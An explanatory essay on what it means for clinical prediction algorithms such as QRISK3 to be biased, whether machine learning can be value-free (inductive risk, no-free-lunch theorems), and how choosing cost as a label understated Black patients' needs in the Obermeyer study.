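# Whether clinical algorithms can be free of normative bias, and how their designers choose what to aim for

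## What does it mean to call a clinical algorithm biased?

A clinical algorithm is a set of rules for turning facts about a patient into something a clinician can act on, such as the chance of a heart attack, a likely diagnosis or a place in a queue. Some are short enough to work out on paper. Others come from machine learning, in which software derives the rules from patterns in many past cases. Health services use both kinds to help decide who gets a drug, a scan or a bed.

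Critics often call clinical algorithms biased and their makers often deny it, partly because the word has more than one meaning. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, on the abstracts of 6,520 articles. They found that some research communities used "bias" to mean a social wrong, while others used it to mean a statistical setting that an engineer can adjust. Two people can therefore disagree about whether an algorithm's score is biased without either being mistaken about the score.

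### The parts of a prediction system

QRISK3, a tool for estimating a patient's risk of heart disease and stroke, is a good example because it is ordinary and its developers published the details.

Developers start with a population, the people whose records they work from. Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and Brindle (2017), in *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, used the records of 7.89 million patients aged 25 to 84 from 981 general practices in England. At the start, none had cardiovascular disease or was taking statins, which lower cholesterol. The developers left out anyone whose postcode had no deprivation score. These people had usually moved into a newly built house or had no permanent home.

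The inputs are the facts about each patient that go into the calculation, including age, ethnic origin (in nine categories), blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and many others. One input, the deprivation score, is a proxy, meaning a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. In this case, a figure for the neighbourhood stands in for the patient's own circumstances.

The label is the recorded answer that developers train a model to reproduce. For QRISK3, it is a code for coronary heart disease, stroke or "mini-stroke" in the patient's general practice, hospital or death record. Because the label is the code rather than the disease itself, a woman whose angina no doctor diagnosed counts as healthy.

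A learning algorithm works through inputs and labels and produces a model. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, a survey of the philosophical literature, keep the two apart and note that arguments about algorithmic bias are nearly always about the model. QRISK3 has one model for women and one for men. Each gives every input a weight, and the ten-year risk takes the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

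where the x's are the patient's values, the w's are the weights, and S is the share of people with reference values on every input who stay free of the disease for ten years. If S were 0.97 and the weighted sum came to 1, the risk would be about 8%. That percentage is the score.

A score affects care only once someone chooses a threshold and an action to recommend for patients who reach it. NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England's health service, recommends that doctors offer 20 mg of atorvastatin, a statin, to patients who score 10% or more. Doctors may also prescribe it to patients below the threshold who have an informed preference for it or whose score seems to underestimate their risk. No quantity of patient records could show that 10% is the right threshold, because that depends on how one weighs preventing a heart attack against years of tablets that many people will take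 without benefit.

### Deviation from a standard

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) use "bias" in an older, more neutral sense, in which it "simply refers to deviation from a standard". The standard is whatever one compares the output with, and it may be statistical, moral, legal, clinical or aesthetic. Fazelpour and Danks add that the deviation has to be systematic. A score that is consistently too low for women over sixty is biased, while one that is too high for some patients and too low for others, with no pattern, is noisy. Calling an algorithm biased in this sense does not by itself mean that the deviation is wrong.

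The same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Danks and London point to American aerospace engineers, of whom 7.8% were women, and speech and language pathologists, of whom 97% were. Both professions deviate from the population at large, but the percentages don't show whether either deviates from what is fair.

A hypothetical triage score shows the same split in a clinical setting. An emergency department has records of 1,000 past patients from the east of its city and 1,000 from the west. A panel of senior doctors reviews the notes and agrees that 200 patients from each side needed a bed. The department had admitted 180 of those 200 from the east but only 120 from the west, and no one who didn't need a bed. The developers use past admission as the label. The inputs are home district and a measure of illness that happens to agree perfectly with the panel.

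The model gives a severely ill patient from the east a score of 90% and an equally ill patient from the west a score of 60%. These scores exactly match past admission rates, which were 180/200 in the east and 120/200 in the west. But by the standard that equal need should get equal treatment, the scores should be the same, and they differ by 30 points.

Who gets admitted depends on the threshold. At 70%, the department admits all 200 of the severely ill easterners and none of the westerners, a far wider gap than its doctors ever produced on their own. At 50%, it admits all 400, so the unequal scores don't affect who gets a bed. Anyone who calls the system biased therefore has to say which part of it is biased and by what standard.

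Suppose the developers drop home district from the inputs. Every severely ill patient now scores 300/400, or 75%. Patients with equal need get equal scores, but measured against past admissions, those scores are 15 points too low for the east and 15 too high for the west. As long as the record treats the two sides differently, no score can both match past admissions and treat equal need equally. Fazelpour and Danks think many public disputes follow this pattern. Defenders of a risk score mean that it is statistically unbiased, while critics mean that it is morally biased, and both can be right when the training data contain an injustice.

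Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, object that this definition would make every crime a "bias", since crime deviates from the standard of lawful behaviour. They prefer the philosopher Thomas Kelly's idea that bias breaks a relevant symmetry by failing to treat like cases alike. A review of Kelly's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes a basketball referee who always gets one kind of foul wrong, equally often for both teams. Most people would call this referee incompetent rather than biased, even though the errors are systematic. The clinical equivalent is a thermometer that reads half a degree high for everybody.

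Berker doubts in *Comments on Kelly* (2025) that "bias" has any neutral sense, and much current usage supports this view. *Bias by Design?* (2025) collects definitions from general and medical AI and finds that they imply a judgement that the outcome is undesirable or unjust. Birhane's encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* (2026) defines the term as performance or outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate" across groups or individuals.

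The objectors may well be right about English usage. But Birhane's list includes both "inaccurate" and "unjust", and the triage score is accurate about past admissions while being unjust to the west of the city. Symmetry still requires a standard, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. Symmetry is also not enough to make a system good. If the score left out district and the threshold were 80%, the department would send all 400 severely ill patients home, even though it would be treating them identically.

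### Where a deviation can enter

Danks and London sort algorithmic biases by where they come in, and name five sources without claiming that the list is complete.

Training data are a familiar source of bias. QRISK3 has an input for severe mental illness, and NICE's committee noted that a high proportion of the patients whose data informed it had moderate or severe depression. Drawing on clinical experience rather than a count of missed heart attacks, the committee judged that schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and other psychoses raise cardiovascular risk more than depression does. A score that is right for the whole category may therefore be too low for a patient with schizophrenia.

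Developers might sometimes want unrepresentative data. Danks and London imagine an algorithm that will guide the allocation of health care across a population. Its decisions will help shape the future population, so a model that accurately reflects today's distribution would help preserve it. If that distribution is unjust, the developers could instead train the algorithm on data that show the distribution they want. They would be deliberately making it biased by a statistical standard so that it can be unbiased by a moral one.

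In the triage example, this would mean changing the label to "admitted" for 60 of the severely ill western patients whom the department sent home, which brings the west up to 180 out of 200. The proposal is a thought experiment, and it has a drawback: a bed manager who used the new score to forecast demand would expect 180 western admissions when the department's old habits produce 120. The proposal also assumes that somebody knows the right distribution. The panel supplied it here, but without a panel the developers would be writing their own guess into the records.

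Danks and London use the term "algorithmic focus" for the choice of which information an algorithm uses. QRISK3, for example, uses ethnic origin. If a law forbade this in decisions about treatment, keeping the input would breach the legal standard, but removing it would pull the predictions away from the observed rates in any group whose risk differs from the average for otherwise similar patients. The developers would have to choose between legal bias and statistical bias, and Danks and London remark that it is then no longer clear what "unbiased" means. Removing the input may not even achieve what the law intends. Fazelpour and Danks warn that other inputs, such as a home postcode, often carry much the same information.

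Processing bias comes from the method of calculation, and developers usually choose it deliberately. Suppose three of a hospital's first four patients with a rare condition die, and the national death rate is 20%. The raw estimate of 75% is very unreliable because it rests on only four patients. A statistician might blend in the national figure as if it came from 16 more patients, which gives (3 + 3.2)/20, or 31%. This estimator is biased by design, since it pulls every estimate towards 20%, but with samples this small it will usually be closer to the true rate. Any method of learning from data may need some assumption of this kind.

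A model can also be sound in the setting it was built for and go wrong in another. Danks and London give the case of a system that moves from a research hospital to a rural clinic, where its predictions become less accurate because the patients differ. If its advice also depends on the hospital's resources, that advice may be morally flawed. For example, sending a borderline patient home to await a scan the next morning is safe only where there is a scanner. They call this transfer context bias and admit that it is hard to distinguish from training data bias, since the fault would lie in the data if the developers had meant the system for rural clinics from the start.

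The last source is interpretation, a mismatch between what an output means and what its user takes it to mean. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were all significant predictors. These mark people who see doctors often and have nothing to do with stroke itself. The checklist warns that such a model may perform unevenly between frequent and infrequent users of health care, but a clinician who took the model's weights as evidence of cause would also misinterpret it.

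Doctors can also correct for an earlier bias when they interpret an algorithm's output. NICE still recommends QRISK3 for people with severe mental illness and asks doctors to apply clinical judgement when they read the score.

### In the data or in the algorithm?

Many engineers would shorten that list to one item, the training data. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed this to a training set of mostly white faces, and said the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. This led to a public argument with Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's AI ethics team.

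Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that the two camps partly meant different things by "algorithm". Bias is obviously impossible if the word means bare mathematics, and obviously possible if it means a whole decision system at work in society. The interesting meaning is the one in between, a set of rules for a particular task. For example, Toronto-area school boards assigned online pupils to virtual classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The data were correct, and the bias came from the rule that assigned pupils alphabetically.

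Alphabetical order is not a learned model, though, so LeCun could dismiss that example. Stinson's stronger point is that developers commonly train models to maximise average accuracy, which favours whatever works for the majority. One of Stinson's examples is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen and often misses dangerously low levels in people with dark skin. Stinson argues that its designers should have made minimising missed cases an aim. Varoquaux (2025), in *AI for health*, blames the data for the same device's errors, because clinical studies included too few people with dark skin.

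A simple example suggests why both explanations are plausible. Suppose a device adds one fixed correction to every reading, that light-skinned users need a correction of 0 and dark-skinned users one of 4 points, and that the calibration sample is 90% light-skinned, like the population. The correction with the smallest average squared error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. Readings are then off by 0.4 points for light-skinned users and 3.6 for dark-skinned users, even though the sample is representative. If the sample is split evenly between the two groups, the correction becomes 2 and every reading is off by 2 points. Changing the algorithm so that the correction varies with skin tone removes the error for both groups, but it also requires someone to record skin tone.

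LeCun's explanation holds when a group is missing from the data, but not in general. *Bias in the Machine?* relays the computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that even correcting the data requires developers to know in advance which attributes matter and to have them reliably recorded for everyone, which is seldom the case. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias lies from who is to blame for it, so finding a fault in a dataset does not show that the people who gathered it were careless.

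### Biased for which purpose?

Varoquaux goes further and argues that data cannot be unbiased in any absolute sense, because bias depends on how the data will be used. Comparing people who have spent two days in hospital with people who stayed at home makes hospitals look very dangerous, because the two groups were in different health to begin with. Even if the records are completely accurate, they are adequate for describing who is ill but a poor basis for judging what hospital care does. Similarly, the triage records are useful for forecasting how many beds the department will fill, but poorly suited to deciding who should get one.

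This seems right but incomplete, because a system's use doesn't determine the standard it should meet. A score used to decide whom to admit could follow past practice, treat equal need equally, or make up for years in which the west of the city was underserved. Designers have to choose, and the standard they choose is the system's normative target.

A team may train its model on past admissions because those records were available, without ever deciding that the old pattern should continue. The model will still favour the east, as if someone had made that decision. This preference is a normative bias because it reflects a judgement about what ought to be, whether or not anyone made it knowingly.

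Choosing a target openly is difficult when people's values differ. Two members of a hospital board with somewhat different values can often vote for the same policy, but Fazelpour and Danks observe that developers can rarely agree on a model in this way, because different values almost always imply different objective functions (the quantities that training maximises or minimises) and therefore different models.

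## Could any learning algorithm be free of values?

People have to choose what a clinical model should aim for, but the learning itself might still be neutral. Once a hospital has chosen a target and gathered its records, a good enough engineer could perhaps let a program find patterns in them without bringing in any view about what is good or fair.

Johnson (2024), in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, argues that a value-free algorithm for decisions about real people is impossible even in principle. She sets aside two easier points, that data reflect a society shaped by human values and that engineers work for for-profit companies. She argues that even a superhuman engineer, immune to such pressures, could not build such an algorithm. Much of her argument comes from philosophers who were writing about scientists, and her contribution is to apply it to machine learning.

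### More than the data

Suppose a hospital gives a standard dose of a drug to patients aged 40, 50 and 60 and finds blood levels of 2, 3 and 4 units. A straight line through these points predicts 5 units at age 70. Adding (age − 40)(age − 50)(age − 60)/1,000 to the line gives a curve that fits the data just as well, because the extra term is zero at all three measured ages, but this curve predicts 11 units at age 70. Measuring more patients would rule out some curves, but no finite number of measurements would leave only one.

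Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It affects every inference beyond what someone has observed, including every prediction about a new patient. Johnson traces the problem to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Past cases support a prediction only if the world stays much as it was, and nobody can show that it will without relying on past cases again. She calls the hope of doing without assumptions "Dragnet objectivity", after the television detective who wanted just the facts.

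A learning algorithm therefore needs assumptions that its data don't supply. Machine learning researchers call these its inductive bias, using "bias" in the neutral sense. One example is a preference for straight lines. Waters and Honenberger give another example, the number of groups a person tells a program to sort cases into. They think such a bias may be acceptable, and advise researchers to try different assumptions and see how the results change.

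*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that machine learning has to rely on concepts or theory to draw any conclusion. These need not involve morality; a theory about how kidneys clear a drug, for example, is not a moral view. The value-free ideal depends on this difference. It holds that only epistemic values, meaning considerations that bear on truth, should influence what people infer from evidence. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, drew up the best-known list of them in 1977: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. The ideal therefore allows someone to prefer the straight line because it is simpler, but not because it would save the hospital money.

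Defenders of the ideal accept that values influence science in other ways. A hospital may build a sepsis alarm because its staff want to save lives, and the ideal applies only to what the developers then conclude from the records. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas describes how philosophers distinguished how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and held that only reason and evidence should justify it.

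### Which values count as epistemic?

Johnson then denies that anyone can draw a firm line between epistemic values and other values. She takes this from the philosopher Helen Longino, who in the 1990s proposed a different list of values from Kuhn's. Her list, drawn from feminist work in science, included novelty, applicability to human needs, and "ontological heterogeneity", which means allowing for many different kinds of thing.

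Some items on the two lists conflict. Kuhn's consistency counts in favour of a theory that agrees with what scientists already accept, while novelty counts against such a theory. Longino thought either could be appropriate, depending on the social setting. If the accepted theories ignore women, a scientist who insists that new theories agree with the old ones helps to keep women overlooked.

Johnson finds two arguments here. What she calls the justification argument concerns how someone could defend a choice of values. Suppose one developer wants a simple model with a fixed form and another wants a flexible one that can allow for differences between patients. To defend simplicity, the first developer will probably have to explain what the model is for and where people will use it, and those are partly social matters. Replying that only epistemic values can settle the question would assume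 the ideal in dispute.

The constitutive argument is meant to show that even a designer who sticks to Kuhn's list will take on social values, because what a value such as simplicity amounts to depends on the world in which someone applies it. Johnson's example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 1992. The clinical trials had not taken into account that men and women metabolise the drug differently on average, and the recommended dose was the same for both. Twenty years later, research on driving found that doctors had been prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women still had enough of the drug in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving.

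Johnson thinks the researchers chose one kind of patient because one is simpler than two. They chose men because their society treated men as the standard human being. Researchers in a society that favoured women would have made the opposite mistake. She accepts that which group becomes the standard depends on history, but argues that researchers must either choose a standard group or choose to sample everyone evenly.

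A defender of the ideal can reasonably reply that the Ambien dose was bad science by purely epistemic standards. It was wrong for about half of the people who might take the drug, and anyone who cared enough about accuracy could have found this out by measuring blood levels in women. On this view, the remedy was more attention to accuracy, which is on Kuhn's own list.

The reply works less well when improving accuracy for one group reduces it for another. In the earlier example of a device with a single correction for all skin tones, the setting with the smallest average squared error left dark-skinned users with an error nine times as large as everyone else's. Judging accuracy by that average involves a decision about how much each person's error should count. The constitutive argument is convincing in cases like this one, but it doesn't follow that every use of simplicity or accuracy involves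 a social value.

### The cost of a mistake

Rudner (1953) gives the classic statement of the argument from inductive risk in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Most people would want far more evidence about the drug, for moral reasons. The argument doesn't depend on blurring any line between kinds of value.

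In *Science and Values*, a paper on how each influences the other, Ratti and Russo credit Douglas with reviving the argument in the 2000s and extending it beyond the final verdict to the choice of methods and the interpretation of data. She gives the example of a study testing whether an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive would cause needless alarm and expensive regulation, and a false negative would leave people breathing something harmful. A scientist who sets the significance level trades one risk against the other. Johnson makes the same point about software that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 70% would be tolerable for switching on office lights, but not for stopping a car from hitting pedestrians.

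In medicine, the argument can be made exact. Let p be a patient's risk of a disease. Treating someone who would have stayed well has a cost C_FP, for a false positive, which covers side effects, expense and worry. Not treating someone who goes on to fall ill has a cost C_FN, for a false negative. Count the right decision as costing nothing in either case. The expected costs are then

treat: (1 − p) × C_FP

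don't treat: p × C_FN

The standard rule for rational choice, which statisticians call the Bayes criterion, is to take the action with the better expected result. Treatment is better when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, and rearranging this gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the threshold for action, and it depends only on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

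Suppose a patient's risk is 8%, and a doctor considers failing to treat someone who needs treatment 19 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. The expected harm is 0.92 from treating and 0.08 × 19, or 1.52, from not treating, so the doctor should treat. With a ratio of 9, the expected harm from not treating is only 0.72, so the doctor should not treat. Two doctors could therefore agree on every fact about this patient, including the 8% risk, and still disagree about whether to prescribe treatment.

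Any threshold for treatment implies a comparison between the harm of missing someone who needed it and the harm of treating someone who didn't, and the formula can be used in reverse to find that comparison. NICE's 10% threshold for statins fits the view that leaving a future heart patient untreated is nine times as bad as treating someone who didn't need it, whether or not anyone on the committee thought of it that way. (Since statins prevent only some heart attacks, leaving such a patient untreated does less harm than the heart attack itself.) A threshold of 50% would imply that the two mistakes were equally bad.

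### Leaving the decision to the doctor

The obvious way to avoid value judgements is for the algorithm to report only a probability, such as 8%. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this for science in general. He agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses.

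Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys. Suppose the chance of live virus is 0.1%. If using a bad batch on monkeys would be 100 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the vet should discard the batch only if the chance is above 1/101, or about 1%, and so should use it. If using a bad batch on children would be 10,000 times as bad, the doctor's limit is about 0.01%, and the doctor should discard it. If a scientist reports the probability, both can make the right decision, but simply declaring the vaccine safe or unsafe would give one of them the wrong advice.

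QRISK3 comes close to this division of labour, since its developers supply the percentage and NICE the threshold.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He argued that a scientist who says the probability is 8% accepts the hypothesis that it is 8%, and that this hypothesis could be wrong too. Jeffrey answered that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that his account looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics books print Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confidence for each one. He thought that such difficulties might defeat his view, but insisted that they gave no support to Rudner's.

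Rudner's objection might apply in a clinic when two versions of a risk score fit the past records equally well, but one gives a patient 8% and the other gives 11%. The developers have to choose which version to release, and with a threshold of 10%, their choice decides whether the patient is offered the drug. They could instead publish both figures, making their uncertainty explicit as Gregor Betz, a recent defender of Jeffrey's position mentioned by Ratti and Russo, wants scientists to do. That would be more honest, but software that must decide whether to show an alert still needs a single number.

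Jeffrey's position has some mathematical support. Suppose developers penalise a forecast q by the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the patient falls ill and 0 if not. For a patient whose true risk is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A model that could tell apart all patients with different risks would therefore minimise its expected penalty by forecasting each patient's true risk, and the developers would not have to say how bad the disease is.

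Real models can't tell all patients apart. If a model lacks the information to separate two equally large groups with risks of 4% and 12%, its best forecast is 8% for everyone. That figure is correct for the two groups combined, but if the threshold for treatment is 10%, the higher-risk group goes untreated. Whoever decides whether the model is good enough to use has to judge how much harm this would do.

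Johnson doesn't claim to have refuted Jeffrey. She allows that a program might come closer than a human scientist to simply updating probabilities, and that a much narrower value-free ideal might hold for such a program. Her main reply is that most machine learning programs also sort people into classes, and a program that prints "refer" or "don't refer" uses a threshold to do so. She adds that people tend to defer to risk scores even when the makers intend them only as advice, and cites evidence that such scores have influenced judges in criminal courts. Jeffrey's proposal also doesn't answer the argument about epistemic values.

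In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) accepts that critics have found faults in Rudner's argument and repairs it for scientists who advise policy makers. She relies partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

Jeffrey seems right that a developer can often leave the threshold to someone else. This makes the developer's work less dependent on values, but somebody still has to set the threshold before the algorithm can affect anyone's care.

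### No free lunch

Other philosophers have tried to prove mathematically that learning needs values. They start from the no-free-lunch theorems, which describe what learning algorithms can achieve without assumptions.

A small example shows how the theorems work. Suppose that three yes-or-no signs, such as fever, cough and a raised white cell count, describe every patient completely, so there are eight kinds of patient. The training records cover five of them. Each of the other three kinds either has the disease or doesn't, which gives eight (2³) possible combinations. Whatever an algorithm predicts for these three kinds, it gets all three right in one combination, two right in three combinations, one right in another three, and none right in the last. The average across the eight combinations is 1.5 out of 3, and an algorithm that always predicted the opposite would have the same average.

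When labels are yes-or-no and the number of possible cases is finite, every learning algorithm gets, on average, exactly half of the cases outside its training set wrong. This average covers every possible labelling of those cases and weights each labelling equally. So each algorithm gets half or more of them wrong on at least one labelling. Sterkenburg (2025), in *Values in Machine Learning*, gives a similar result for randomly sampled data: for every learning algorithm, there is some possible population on which it will very probably do badly.

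Dotan's *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2020) bases an argument about values on these theorems. Her earlier outline, *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, explains why she wanted a theorem. Philosophers usually show the influence of values through examples, often from politically sensitive fields, and a critic can dismiss these as the failings of particular scientists or subjects. A theorem about all learning algorithms would apply to every science.

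Dotan argues that if we assume nothing about the problem, accuracy gives us no reason to prefer one hypothesis about new cases to another. Other epistemic values can't help, because we usually trust simplicity, for example, on the grounds that simple theories are more likely to be accurate. She concludes that something else has to guide the choice, and that non-epistemic values are the natural candidates.

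The theorem shows that a learner needs assumptions. It doesn't show that all algorithms are equally good in a hospital, because their equal average performance depends on giving the same weight to every possible world, including worlds in which a patient's symptoms have nothing to do with the patient's disease. Sterkenburg says that this weighting amounts to assuming from the start that nothing can be learned.

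Wolpert, who proved early versions of the no-free-lunch theorems, replies to this kind of complaint in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021). He says the theorems don't concern only equal weightings of the possible worlds. Loosely speaking, as many weightings make algorithm A better than algorithm B as make B better than A. But this count only matters to a developer who takes all the weightings equally seriously, and a developer who knows some physiology has no reason to. Wolpert also points out that there are many "free lunch" theorems.

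### What accuracy can justify

Sterkenburg thinks both Johnson and Dotan move too quickly from the need for assumptions to the need for non-epistemic values. He divides a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning from data and a set of assumptions about the particular problem. In his view, there can be good epistemic reasons for each.

A common general rule is to take a list of candidate models and choose the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Statisticians can prove that this works, in a limited sense. Suppose that there are N models on the list, and that a developer wants the chosen model's error rate on new patients to be within ε of the best model's, with at most a probability δ of failing. It is enough to have n records, where

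n ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2N/δ)

For 1,000 models, a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance of failing, this comes to about 8,500 records. The result holds for any population, provided the records are independent random draws from the population the model will serve. It gives a developer a reason based on accuracy to use the rule.

However, the guarantee compares the chosen model only with the others on the list. If the outcome depends on kidney function and all 1,000 models ignore it, even the best of them may be poor. Sterkenburg's earlier paper *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a model-relative justification and contrasts it with an absolute one, which the no-free-lunch theorems rule out.

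So developers need a reason for choosing one list over another, and Sterkenburg answers that they often know something about the problem. He discusses a program that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes on American mail. They designed its network around facts about images. For example, a feature worth detecting in one corner of a picture is probably worth detecting in the others, and a slightly shifted 7 is still a 7. These assumptions went beyond the training data, but LeCun's team made them because they thought they were true.

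This is a convincing answer to Dotan. She is right that accuracy can't favour any hypothesis when we assume nothing, but developers always start with some assumptions. The hospital that measured blood levels at 40, 50 and 60 can use what pharmacologists know about ageing and the kidneys to choose between the line and the curve. A commitment to equality wouldn't help it predict the level at 70.

Sterkenburg also argues that if Hume was right and our assumptions about the world have no ultimate justification, moral values can't provide one either, since that would solve Hume's problem. Johnson suggests in a footnote that people have to stop giving reasons somewhere, and that where to stop is a practical decision, which brings in non-epistemic values. Sterkenburg replies that this assumes designers have to make such a decision, when LeCun's team could design their network without taking a position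 on Hume's problem.

He also doubts that the argument about epistemic values applies to the general learning rules. That argument relies on the social setting in which someone designs an algorithm, but these rules come from theoretical work on how to learn accurately from any data. A developer in a hospital can appeal to that work whatever the hospital is like.

### Convenience and morality

Sterkenburg thinks that other values always get into real algorithms, and he is not defending the value-free ideal. LeCun's team, for instance, wanted few mistakes, but their training method adjusts a network in small steps and needs an error measure that changes smoothly, which a simple count of mistakes does not. The team used squared error, though the evidence didn't require that choice. Theorists likewise often assume that records are independent draws from one population because this makes the mathematics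 manageable, even though the assumption is doubtful for many real problems.

These choices show that algorithm design is not purely epistemic, but it would be odd to call them moral. A developer who picks squared error because it is easy to compute hasn't taken a position on what anyone deserves. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical considerations belong with social and ethical values. Among the philosophers he cites, Tobias Henschen keeps the two apart, while Matthew Brown replies that practical considerations are just as much of a problem for the value-free ideal.

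Brown's reply is fair if the ideal is that only epistemic values should count. For someone worried about hidden moral judgements in medicine, the difference between practical and moral choices matters, although a practical choice can become a moral one. Suppose that a hospital leaves doctors' free-text notes out of its model because processing them would cost too much. At first this is only a financial choice. Then the developers find that the symptoms of patients who need an interpreter are often recorded only in the notes, and that the model misses many of these patients. If the hospital still leaves the notes out, it has made a moral judgement that the savings are worth those misses.

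The arguments in this debate therefore support different conclusions. Underdetermination and the no-free-lunch theorems show that every learning algorithm needs assumptions, but those assumptions can be ordinary beliefs about kidneys or images. The practical details of design show that no real algorithm is purely epistemic. The argument that epistemic values can't be separated from other values shows that some choices that look technical involve moral judgments, particularly choices about whose errors count for how much, but it doesn't show that all of them do.

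The argument from inductive risk supports the strongest conclusion, which is that whenever an algorithm's output leads to treating some people and not others, someone has judged how bad each kind of mistake is, or has acted as if they had. Sterkenburg doesn't dispute this argument and says philosophers generally regard it as the best one against the value-free ideal.

Developers can also build the judgement into the training. For example, they can set the training program to penalise each miss 19 times as heavily as each false alarm. The algorithm is then trained to recommend treatment for everyone whose risk is above 5%. A doctor who sees only "treat" or "don't treat" can't tell that someone chose 19 rather than 9.

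## What should a clinical model be trained to predict?

A hospital that has decided how much worse a miss is than a false alarm still has to decide what counts as a miss, which depends on the label the model's developers choose. Developers rarely have a record of exactly what they care about, such as how ill someone is or how much a treatment would help, so they usually train on something close to it that a hospital or an insurer has already recorded.

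### Cost in place of need

The best-known case concerns American programmes that offer patients with complex health needs dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating care. Places are expensive, so health systems have relied on commercial software to choose who gets them. Such tools scored about 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates from 2019.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used tools at a large academic hospital. They had scores and health records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the programme. For patients below that cutoff but above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider it.

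The software's stated aim was to find people with complex health needs. It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year from a year of insurance claims, with race left out. It predicted spending about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, spending in the following year was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of conditions. They had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

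Everyone in the study had insurance, but an insured patient may still lack transport or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Patients with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted cost accurately was bound to understate how ill Black patients were.

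To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kinds of input and by the same method, changing only what each predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
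| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. But the group then accounted for 12.1% of spending instead of 16.5%, which would matter to a health system that ran the programme to save money.

The paper's abstract gives a larger rise, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the researchers calculated it differently. They kept the original scores and replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The result shows how large the gap was, and none of the three new models came close to 46.5%.

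Doctors could see their patients' records but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Among people with similar scores, picking at random would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions would have made it 26.9%. Ignoring the original scores and picking the people with the most predicted chronic conditions overall would have made it 29.2%.

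After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Researchers and manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training method, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 the two teams were planning to put an improved label into a later version of the product, though the researchers warned that other manufacturers might not respond in the same way.

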